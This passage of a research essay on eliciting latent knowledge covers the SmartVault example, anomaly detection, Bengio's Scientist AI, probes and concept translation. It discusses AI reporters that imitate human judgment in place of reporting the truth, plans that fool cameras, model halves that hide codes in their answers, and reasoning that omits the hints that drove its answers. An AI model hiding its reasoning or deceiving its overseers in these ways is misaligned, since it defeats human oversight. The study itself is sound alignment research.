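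The method also weights mismatches without regard to whether anyone cares about them. Suppose the SmartVault's owner has no concept of a hacked camera, and the predictor has a state in which the diamond is gone and the camera is playing a recording. Translating this state as "diamond present" gives a smaller mismatch on the sensor terms, because the video shows the diamond. The terms for what happens next may fit "diamond gone" better. The method picks the translation with the smaller total mismatch, though the owner would gladly accept a worse match to the video to learn about the theft.

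De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and he leaves continuous models and time steps of different sizes to others.

### When a state counts as a belief

Even with a map in hand, one can ask whether what it reads is something the system *believes*. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for large language models. All of them come in degrees:

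- *Accuracy*: the representation mostly marks true sentences as true, on subjects where the system ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and survives rephrasing, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- *Use*: the system relies on it in deciding what to output.

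The first condition, accuracy, comes from a principle of charity in the work of Lewis and the philosopher Donald Davidson. To interpret a speaker at all, we have to start by assuming that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. But accuracy is easy to achieve by accident. Earlier researchers had trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to distinguish true sentences from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negations.

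Coherence can be tested without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, for example, but a coherent translation must count exactly one of those answers as true. However, a translation that matches what most Westerners believe can be roughly as coherent as one that matches the truth, and so can one that matches what is true in some other possible world. This is a practical form of Putnam's difficulty, which is that many structures satisfy the same logical constraints.

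The most promising condition for separating competing translations is use, meaning whether the model relies on a representation when it decides what to write. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If somebody edits its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, the representation was probably functioning as a belief. But a model trained to continue human text also constantly uses a representation of what people would say, so that representation could meet the condition too. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that no comprehensive test for use exists, because nobody has a good overall explanation of how these models decide what to write.

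They accept that no representation may meet the conditions, in which case they think talk of beliefs would not be very helpful. Chalmers, by contrast, would settle for generalised attitudes that don't require a mind, such as a thermostat representing the temperature as 60 degrees and aiming at 70. He also insists on separating attitudes from contents. A system that represents an earthquake might believe that it has happened, assume it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal, and a map that identifies only the concept "earthquake" doesn't distinguish between these. As a long-term aim, he proposes a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes in words. He expects some entries to need new notation because no human sentence expresses them.

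### Miasma and the replaced chair

Indeterminacy is easiest to find where human concepts are vague or mistaken. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that knows flu comes from viruses, working for people who blame "miasma", or bad air. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues would like the system to say that miasma was present, because something real caused the pattern that these people use the word to explain. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the system should say that it was not. But "there is no such thing as miasma" is also a defensible answer in both cases. The way these people use the word doesn't clearly determine which translation is correct, and Christiano and colleagues would not consider either answer dishonest.

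Their other example is a version of the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about a ship replaced plank by plank. If someone asks a system that models the world as constantly changing fields whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, it should say yes. If somebody has secretly replaced the chair piece by piece in the meantime, "the same chair" becomes doubtful. But "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is plainly false on any reasonable translation. An owner can often get around a vague question by asking *why* things look as they do.

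Christiano and colleagues therefore look for cases where the theory of meaning makes no difference. Besides the tests for latent knowledge described earlier, their informal criteria for saying that a system knew better include these:

- The question is plainly about something in the outside world, and the two answers differ by far more than any vagueness in the words.
- The thing in question has observable effects that the person asking roughly understands.
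- The system can predict how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases.

They don't claim that knowledge always requires all of these conditions. But a system that meets every condition and still gives the wrong answer has failed on any plausible account of knowledge, and they say that every training method they know of can fail in this way. Similarly, although replacing a diamond's carbon atoms with other carbon atoms over many years is a borderline case of theft, swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is clearly theft.

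This reply seems right about the SmartVault. It also means that a reporter needs only one of several equally good translations, so what matters is the length of the shortest acceptable one. Indeterminacy may reduce that length but can't increase it. The human simulator's map c\* is not acceptable, because it assigns "diamond present" to a state in which the predictor predicts that the stone would fail a jeweller's test. It is difficult to write a rule that excludes c\* without also having to settle what miasma is.

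## The case that honesty needs only part of the translation

The SmartVault's owner wants to know whether the diamond is in the room, along with perhaps a few dozen other plain facts. She doesn't need to settle what miasma is, and the rest of what the predictor has inferred can stay untranslated. If a reporter can be honest about the plain facts alone, the length of the full translation may not matter. Several approaches need only part of the translation, and each has a drawback.

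### Plain questions

Christiano and colleagues call this approach *narrow elicitation*. Because the reporter answers only plain questions, it doesn't have to teach the owner new concepts. But important things may be happening that she has no way to ask about.

When a system looks after people instead of a diamond, the main question is why they look fine on camera. A viewer assumes a simple causal story in which the system kept these people safe, they went on living normally, and a working camera recorded them. Christiano and colleagues list six other ways to get the same video, and for each one the table gives a plain question that would expose it.

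| How the normal-looking video comes about | Question that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The data don't come from the camera | Did the camera record this? |
| The camera's light detectors have failed | Is the camera responding to light from the room? |
| The camera points at a moving picture of a person | Is there anybody in front of the camera? |
| The camera films automata built to look human | Are those people? |
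| The camera films actors trained to look happy | Are they pretending? |
| The camera films the original people, but tiny computers control some of their neurons | Are they acting for the reasons people usually do? |

All six need somebody to do extra work. A moving picture could show almost anything, so it will show people eating an ordinary breakfast only if someone made it look that way. The reporter doesn't have to describe the trick. Christiano and colleagues would even accept "it just happened by chance", as long as the reporter doesn't claim the usual story is true.

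Asking about causes, which avoided the puzzle of the replaced chair, also helps with things that a system has made. If someone asks a system to put a strawberry on a plate and it assembles one from scratch, it may be unclear whether that arrangement of atoms counts as a strawberry, but it is clear that nobody picked it from a plant. You can trace an ordinary strawberry back to a plant, to the seed that the plant grew from, and eventually to a plant that existed before the system did anything unusual. The translation then needs a way to follow causes backwards and an uncontroversial place to stop, which may take far fewer bits than a rule that covers every strawberry-like object.

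A narrow reporter can leave unreported any interference that stays within what people regard as noise. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his brain make him say "7". Christiano and colleagues would let the reporter attribute this to randomness, because Alice never expected a more detailed explanation. If she had instead asked for the capital of France, and a machine had replaced the part of Bob's brain that remembers it, "He learned it at school" would be plainly false. The gap is serious because a system could change the course of someone's life through many small choices that each look random. Christiano and colleagues treat subtle manipulation as a further problem that needs its own solution.

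They still think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough for safety. If it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so a system that keeps things going well should rarely face the ambiguous cases. (They also hope to define a system's goals using such answers, which is a more ambitious use of them.)

Translating fewer concepts makes the translation shorter, but training still has to find the reporter that uses it. The same is true of using separate reporters for narrow kinds of question.

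### Flagging an unusual cause

If the owner needs only a warning that something is different from usual, perhaps nothing has to answer questions in English at all. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a method based on this idea:

1. Collect situations in which the camera shows the diamond and the diamond is really there.
2. Find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts such a specific pattern in these situations, with millions of pixels forming a diamond that looks consistent from every angle and doesn't change.
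3. When the predictor forecasts the same pattern for a new plan, test whether the explanation still applies.

The method needs an explanation that starts from the predictor's parameters and inputs and shows how they produce the pattern. "Developers trained it to match reality" is true but doesn't show this. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms, and the picture stays the same because the arrangement does. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same even though the arrangement of atoms has changed, so the explanation fails. ARC argues that it would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't shift them, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance that somebody engineered to end in the same arrangement.

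One of ARC's suggested test cases uses the Game of Life. Two sensors sit on a 100 by 100 grid, at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In the training data, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled diagonally from one to the other. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The readings are the same in both cases, so the method has to tell the cases apart by how the predictor arrives at those readings. ARC expects that an ordinary classifier could also learn to do this, since there is little reason for imitation to be easier in such a small world. The example would therefore test whether the method works without showing whether it is needed.

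This method looks for unusual processing rather than unusual inputs, which are what ordinary anomaly detection looks for. In ARC's general statement, f is a number computed from the model's output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. For a new input x\*, the goal is to determine how much of the difference between f(x\*) and the average of f in training comes from the same causes that made f vary in training.

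Nobody has to read the explanation, so it can stay in the predictor's own terms. Since the method doesn't train anything to reproduce people's answers, it also doesn't reward a human simulator. People still rely on their own concepts to choose the examples, because somebody has to judge that the diamond was really there. If a few examples contain tampering that nobody noticed, the explanation of normal cases may cover tampering too.

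The drawback is that an alarm doesn't show what happened. It might sound because a thief has swapped the diamond or because the owner has installed a new kind of lamp. She can add harmless cases to the examples as she finds them. But a powerful system is useful partly because it finds new ways to do things, and rejecting every plan with an unfamiliar mechanism would waste much of that ability.

A larger difficulty is that nobody has an adequate definition of "explanation". ARC's candidate in 2022 was a kind of heuristic argument, which treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. Even with a good definition, ARC thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later essay by an ARC researcher speaking only for himself, is more pessimistic about the method's progress.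 It says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but they have mostly set the method aside while they work on understanding why models perform well at all.

The same essay raises a problem with looking for explanations, or a translation, inside a finished predictor. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible inspection reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a model's parameters were scrambled like this, a short translation could exist but be infeasible to find. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms.

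### Making the predictor work in human terms

Developers could also change the predictor so that it has to use human concepts to make its predictions. Suppose they split it into two halves, and the first half receives the opening video and the actions. The second half has to predict the rest of the video, but it can get information only by asking the first half questions in English. If the first half answers as a human observer would, it passes on only what a person could have worked out, and the predictions get worse whenever the outcome depends on something people would miss. Honest answers pass on more, so training for accurate prediction should also favour translation.

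This design loses detail. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is enough to outline a robbery but far too little to describe the changing light on a wall. Allowing more questions would preserve more detail but make the design easier to evade. The second half could ask for the original input piece by piece and do all the reasoning itself, where nobody can see it. The two halves could also hide a code in the answers, as in the proposals from the prize contest. Developers could penalise long or unnatural answers, but this might make the predictions worse again.

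Another design puts a simulated person in the middle of the computation. The predictor runs for the first third of the time and converts its conclusions into her beliefs. She thinks for the second third, and the predictor uses her conclusions in the last. Her thinking improves the prediction only if the predictor gives her beliefs she can use. The reporter only has to read those beliefs, which have the same format however large the predictor becomes. In training, developers would vary when the handover happens, so that the predictor can't easily produce one set of beliefs for her to think with and another for the reporter. After training, they could run the predictor without her and consult her only for answers, so the loss of accuracy from including her need not be permanent.

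However, the predictor can help her without telling her everything it has inferred. For example, it could predict what several extra cameras around the room would show and give her those pictures. They would be accurate, and she could reason from them very well. But a plan might make the diamond look safe on the extra cameras too, even though it wasn't. She would believe that the diamond was safe, and the reporter would say so.

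All these designs have the greatest drawbacks when the predictor would otherwise have used very different variables, which is when the owner most needs help. The drawbacks are smallest when human concepts are already good for prediction, but then the translation was probably short anyway.

### A world model made of sentences

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes building the world model out of human sentences from the start. He calls the design "Scientist AI" and founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal account, in which each variable has a sentence as its name and is either true or false.

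Before training, a program rewrites all the source material as statements that are known to be true. Measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems can appear as plain facts. Nearly everything else is recorded only as something somebody said. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* contrasts "Newton has an apple" with "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666".

Training then brings a predictor Q as close as possible to the probabilities

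Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, Dₙ is the set of n records, and P₀ gives the probabilities before anyone has seen the records. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, the system has to treat "X is true" as part of a possible explanation. It therefore learns to assign a probability to X itself, even if no record states X as a fact.

Some invented numbers show the difference. A watchman writes "diamond in place" in his log. Before reading the log, the system gives the diamond a 0.9 chance of being there. The watchman writes this entry 99 per cent of the time when the diamond is there and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't, because he often copies the previous line. After reading the entry, the system's probability becomes

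(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.891 / 0.951 ≈ 0.94.

A scale under the pedestal then gives a reading that is a hundred times more likely if the diamond is gone than if it is still there. The probability of "the diamond is there" falls to about 0.13, while "the watchman wrote that it was there" remains certain. The direct translator's answer corresponds to the first sentence and the human simulator's to the second. Both sentences are in the same model, so the owner chooses which answer she gets by how she phrases her question.

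Giving a variable an English name doesn't guarantee that it has the English meaning. Bengio and colleagues argue that a variable gets its meaning from everything it helps to explain, including measurements, paraphrases, translations and the claims of people who disagree. The same words name a fact and the content of a claim about it, so using one representation for both should compress the data most efficiently. A variable with a hidden meaning of its own would take extra bits, which would be justified only if it explained the data better. This argument is reasonable, but they don't claim to have proved it. They assume that, with enough data and computation, the system won't confidently rule out the intended reading of a sentence, and they recommend testing this assumption in any real system.

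Their design therefore moves the translation into training. The records have to distinguish "the diamond is there" from "a careful observer would conclude that the diamond is there", which agree almost everywhere. The two differ when an instrument detects something that observers missed, as the scale did. Records of such cases give the design an advantage over a reporter trained only on people's labels. The size of the advantage depends on how many of these records there are, and on whether what the system learns from them carries over to subjects that instruments rarely cover.

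After his 2025 talk, someone asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest. He said the meanings of the variables might drift during training, which he had arguments against but couldn't completely rule out. He suggested testing whether the variables still mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. Such tests should catch a variable whose meaning has changed altogether. They are less likely to catch one that matches human judgment even when people are fooled, because an ordinary language model may also match human judgment in those cases.

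The system can also answer "unknown" instead of "true" or "false", and Bengio accepts that it may sometimes not report something it knows. He claims that, with enough data and computation, people can trust its confident answers. In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues choose a tolerance ρ and count it as a failure when Q is within ρ/2 of certainty but Pₙ isn't within ρ of it. If ρ is 0.1, for example, a Q of 0.97 is a failure when Pₙ is 0.85. They prove that the share of such failures shrinks towards zero as training continues, assuming that Q converges to Pₙ on the kinds of query it will receive.

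That still allows Q to be confidently wrong on rare queries. A search through many thousands of plans might find these queries, since a harmful plan that Q wrongly rates as safe would score well. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their analysis. They also measure honesty against Pₙ, which may itself be wrong if the records contain too little information.

They argue that a system trained this way could in principle use sentences and still predict text as well as an ordinary language model. They haven't tested this, and they give requirements for the program that rewrites the sources but no finished algorithm. They also acknowledge that the network might contain beliefs it can't express as sentences, so the approach doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

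### Written reasoning as a report

Today's language models write out much of their reasoning, although nobody built their world models from sentences. A model that works through a problem step by step reads each word it writes before producing the next, so some of its working memory is in ordinary language. If it writes "the camera will be playing a recording, so the owner won't notice", the owner can understand the plan without a translation.

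But the text is only part of the computation. The model produces each word through many internal steps in its own variables, so it can write a sentence for reasons that don't appear in the sentence. In ARC's example, a character in a story answers a factual question incorrectly. The model might not know the answer, or it might know it and think that the character doesn't. The text could be the same in both cases. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues worried that as models became harder to understand, it would be less clear whether their words explained their own beliefs or only predicted what a person would say. A written argument could similarly be a prediction of how a person would argue.

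One way to test this is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model then switches to C without mentioning the professor in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. In tests of this kind by Anthropic researchers in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only about a quarter of the time.

Written reasoning should be more informative when a model can't solve the problem without it. To multiply two twenty-digit numbers, for example, a model may need to write down the intermediate results, and an error in one of them should carry through to the answer. An experimenter can check this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the model is using the text, though the words might not mean the same thing to the model as they do to a reader.

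Scientist AI would build this dependence into the system. It calculates its answer from the probabilities Q assigns to each statement in an explanation, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. In an ordinary language model, the answer can depend much less on the text. A written plan to deceive the camera is still a good reason to stop the system, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the camera is showing the truth, especially when the model could have worked out the deception without writing it down.

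## How close models' concepts are to ours, and how long the measured translations are

The translation's length depends first on how closely a trained network's variables already resemble human concepts. Researchers have compared networks with one another and with people, and they have built small translations whose size we can work out. Nobody has measured a translation for anything like the SmartVault's predictor.

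### Do networks converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they get larger and learn more tasks. They gave three reasons: the more tasks a network learns, the fewer representations work well for all of them; larger networks are more likely to find the best representation; and training tends to favour simple solutions. If they are right, a network's variables depend mostly on the world, as the natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts.

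They also proved a result for an idealised world in which every photograph or caption corresponds to exactly one event. Suppose a network learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together. It then ends up with the similarities

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant,

where P(a | b) is the probability of finding a near b. Captions occur together exactly as often as the events they describe, and so do photographs, so a network trained on either learns the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

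To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues compared networks that process only pictures with language models that process only text. They took pictures with captions from Wikipedia, found the ten nearest neighbours of each picture according to the vision network, and did the same for its caption in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Better language models scored higher, but the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Among 78 vision networks, the more capable ones also resembled one another more closely. The paper left open whether 0.16 meant strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

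*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measure it. Many measures compare the overall geometry of two networks' activations. Their scores show some similarity even between two sets of random numbers, and the scores rise as the networks get wider. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers to compare, and the more pairs there are, the higher the best score will be by chance.

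Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and computing the score again many times. If τ is a level that shuffled data exceed at most 5 per cent of the time, and s is the score for the real pairs, the corrected score is

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. The networks agreed increasingly on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

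This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a maximum over layers can by itself remove the trend, so convergence in overall geometry remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two groups of measures differ both in what they compare and in how large a neighbourhood they cover, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

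Adding more pictures is a more damaging test for the short-translation view. With only 1,024 pictures, two networks may pick the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the collection to 15 million and found that the overlap between pictures and text among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A vision network might now find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of networks that worked with the same kind of data still agreed well, with overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between pictures and text also held steady as the collection grew when the neighbourhood was the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten.

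So the networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that on reasoning benchmarks, recent models no longer followed the trend of 2024. They kept the vision network fixed in each comparison, so better vision networks might still raise the limit on agreement. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), averaging over several captions of each picture also increased agreement, up to about ten captions.

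Coarse agreement would not be enough for the SmartVault's owner, because she needs a translation that distinguishes a diamond from a convincing glass copy, and the two are close on almost any measure of visual similarity.

A low similarity score doesn't imply a long translation. Huh and colleagues describe earlier work in which a single linear projection from a vision network let a language model caption pictures and answer questions about them. A projection from 1,024 dimensions to 4,096, for example, has about 4.2 million weights, which take up about 4.2 megabytes at 8 bits each. The same projection serves every visual concept the language model can use. Two networks can arrange their details quite differently and still have a fairly short map between them, because the map only has to preserve the information the second network needs.

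All these comparisons are between networks, and two networks could share a concept that no person has. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for some convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus about what the networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that measured agreement may be a spurious correlation unless something determines what the representations are about. This is the same problem as choosing among maps, and a similarity score can't solve it.

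### Human categories and repeated training runs

Direct comparisons with people show a similar split between broad categories and details. In 2025 Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models' groupings of words with categories from classic psychology experiments. The groupings matched human categories such as "bird" and "furniture" well above chance. But the models were much worse at reproducing people's judgments of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The match is sometimes closer, as it is for colour: Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them.

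For plain questions, where a category ends matters more than which members are most typical, so the mismatch over typicality may do little harm. But psychology experiments mostly use familiar objects in ordinary circumstances, and a system that searches for unusual plans will produce cases that nobody has tested on people.

The pointer argument also assumed that somebody could make a numbered list of a network's features. Researchers often make such lists with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a small number of features at a time. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model with the same data, changing only the random starting point. Each list had about 131,000 features, and only 30 per cent were shared. Since the language model didn't change, the differences came from the autoencoders.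 An address therefore has meaning only with the list it refers to, and that list takes far more bits than the address.

Separate training runs can also produce different features. A 2024 study of five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting points found that 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts in the other models. That probably understates what the models share, since a network can spread one concept over many neurons. Vision networks with different architectures have some neurons that respond to the same patterns, and their early layers are more interchangeable than their later ones. Shi and colleagues examined thousands of runs and concluded that the training procedure and its objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably.

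If features move between training runs, a list of their locations in one predictor won't work for the next, and developers have to find the translation again for each new predictor. This adds little to the description length if one short procedure finds the features every time.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Language models learn from human writing, so it's unsurprising that their concepts somewhat resemble ours. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess system, is a harder test of this resemblance because it learned by playing against itself, without human games. Earlier researchers had still found human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

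They assumed that each concept is a direction v in the activations of one layer. Let z⁺ be the activations for a position where the concept is present and z⁻ those for one where it is absent. Their method finds the v with the smallest total weight that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for all the examples. Keeping the total weight small encourages v to use few of the layer's dimensions. For known concepts, human labels determine which positions are which. For unknown ones, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own search, and compared the line of play it chose with lines it considered and rejected. The idea is that some concept explains the choice.

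They first checked the method on known concepts, where a random direction would satisfy about half of the comparisons. In one late layer, directions for the presence of particular pieces satisfied 99 per cent of comparisons on new positions, and directions for strategic themes satisfied 92 per cent. For a set of concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, the figure was 76 per cent. So a single direction in AlphaZero can match some human concepts closely and others only roughly.

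Schut and colleagues then filtered the unknown concepts for *teachability* and *novelty*. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. It improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. To pass the novelty filter, a concept had to be reconstructed better from activations from AlphaZero's games than from activations from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

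The researchers gave four top grandmasters chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four were better at finding its moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts. Their comments suggested they understood its plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that broke usual human principles.

This is good evidence that people can learn at least some concepts they didn't have before. But the study had only four players, all among the best in the world, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. We also can't infer from the study what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the players saw only concepts that had passed the teachability filter. The grandmasters learned from examples, without being given a name or definition, so they had to work out for themselves what the positions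 had in common.

The study also gives some idea of how long a translation would be. The layer has 16,384 dimensions, so a direction with 8 bits for each takes 131,072 bits, or 16 kilobytes. If only 100 of the weights matter, listing them takes about 2,200 bits, because each needs 14 bits for its index and 8 for its value. A translation could instead contain labelled boards and the search method, which every concept could share. For some piece concepts, around ten labelled positions were enough to find a direction nearly as good as the one from the full data. A chessboard fits into 256 bits, at four bits per square, so ten boards take 2,560 bits, and compression might bring that below 2,200. That is short for a concept in a network that never saw a human game, although "there is a bishop on the board" is about as simple as a chess concept can be.

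### New words for machine concepts

If people lack a concept, a reporter can't simply name it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that communication between them will need new words in both directions. They don't think scale will close the gap, because although systems may have become more like us while approaching human performance, a system that surpasses people will have to rely on things people don't yet understand. New labels would also guard against wishful thinking. Someone who finds a neuron that responds to positive reviews and calls it the "sentiment neuron" may forget to check how it differs from what people mean by sentiment.

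Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary English may be able to express any concept, but they compare this to talking about houses without the word "house". For honesty, the possibility matters more than the awkwardness, because a reporter could use the long description without anyone having to learn a new word first. A new word would shorten the reporter's answer, but the listener would then need its definition.

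Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary without changing anything else. A language model turns each word into a row of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers put the new word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", pair these with answers that show the desired quality, and adjust only the new word's embedding until the model tends to produce such answers. In an early experiment, they asked Gemma, a small Google model, to guess a number between 1 and 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and had only about a 20 per cent chance of naming the right number within 100 guesses. A new word trained to mean "different from before" made its guesses much more varied.

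Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues then tested whether Gemma could explain its new words (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025). They trained one word for each of seven qualities, then asked Gemma to give synonyms for each word and answer a questionnaire about its meaning. A larger model condensed the answers into a paragraph of instructions. To check an explanation, they put it in place of the new word and measured how far Gemma's behaviour moved from its default towards the training examples. The table gives the results for four of the qualities and the average for all seven.

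| Quality | New word | Paragraph | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

On average, a paragraph of English therefore did nearly as much as the embedding. The embedding takes 20,480 bits if it has 2,560 numbers at 8 bits each, while a 500-character paragraph takes 4,000. For most of these qualities, the English specification was both shorter and readable.

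But a description that controls the model may not inform a person. The paragraph for wrong answers told Gemma to be confused or unhelpful, to choose random words and to leave sentences unfinished. Someone reading it would be unlikely to guess that the training answers were complete but false sentences. Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word included "lack", and requests for "a lack answer" reduced its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word had a similar effect on Gemini, a larger Google model. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. If a reporter used one, its English answer would mean something different to the system than to the system's owner.

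Most of these experiments also start from qualities that people chose and already understood, so they test communication from people to machines more than the reverse. One exception was a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, a quality with no obvious human name. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word and 28 per cent when given only a few examples. So a system can use a word for something people can't easily describe, but the word doesn't help people understand it.

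### The size of a probe

Probes are the simplest reporters that researchers actually build. A linear probe for one property, such as whether a sentence is about the past, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)).

Here h is the row of activations, w is the row of weights and b is a single number that shifts the threshold. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, at 8 bits per weight, the weights take 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 bits, or about 4 kilobytes. That exceeds the 1,000 bits per concept at which imitation became shorter in the invented example. But this storage size is only an upper limit, because many of the weights could be rounded or dropped without changing the answers.

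A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the network represents the property, either. With 4,096 weights and a threshold, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on 4,097 examples, even random ones. Larger probes can learn much of the task themselves. Researchers therefore need a measure that accounts for how much the probe itself has to learn.

*Minimum-description-length probing*, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov introduced in 2020, is one way to measure the length of a translation. In a simple example, Alice and Bob both have the network's activations for 10,000 sentences, but only Alice knows the yes-or-no labels. Without a probe, she needs to send 10,000 bits for Bob to recover every label. With a probe that gives its predicted label a 99 per cent chance and is right 99 per cent of the time, she needs about 0.081 bits per label to correct its mistakes, or 808 bits in total. But if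 she also sends the probe's weights at 8 bits each, the total is over 33,000 bits, which is more than she would need to send the labels directly.

She can avoid sending the weights by letting Bob train the same probe as the labels arrive:

1. She sends the first 100 labels directly, which takes 100 bits.
2. Both train a probe on those labels. Suppose it is 90 per cent accurate. With its help, the next 900 labels take 422 bits.
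3. Both retrain it on all 1,000 labels. Suppose it is now 99 per cent accurate. The remaining 9,000 labels take 727 bits.

The total is about 1,249 bits. If Bob had started with the final probe, all the labels would have taken 808, so learning the probe added about 441 bits, compared with the 32,768 needed to store it. The accuracies in this example are invented. In general, the total is the number of bits for the first block of labels plus the sum of −log₂ p over all later labels, where p is the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct label. Random labels would take about 10,000 bits because earlier ones don't help predict later ones. Voita and Titov found that this measure clearly separates real properties of language from random labels that a large probe can learn with similar accuracy.

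441 bits is a rough estimate of the conditional description length of one concept, excluding the training method, which all concepts share. A low estimate would be good evidence that the concept is easy to extract from the network. A high estimate would be weaker evidence that it is hard to extract, since a better probe might learn the concept from fewer labels.

The figure also depends on whose labels Alice sends. If people wrote them, it is the length of a rule that reproduces people's labels, and a short rule might track what people believe rather than what is true. Contrast-consistent search tries to avoid using labels by looking for a direction that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely. Each probe is trained for only one question, so the owner has to know what she wants to ask before anyone trains it.

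### Language models that read activations

An *activation decoder* is a language model that receives another model's activations along with a question in English, and answers in words. It can take questions it was not trained on. This is close to the reporter that ARC imagined. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested such decoders on tasks far from their training data. For one task, they trained a model to play Taboo, in which it had to lead the user to a secret word without saying it. From the model's activations, a decoder identified both the game and the word, "tree".

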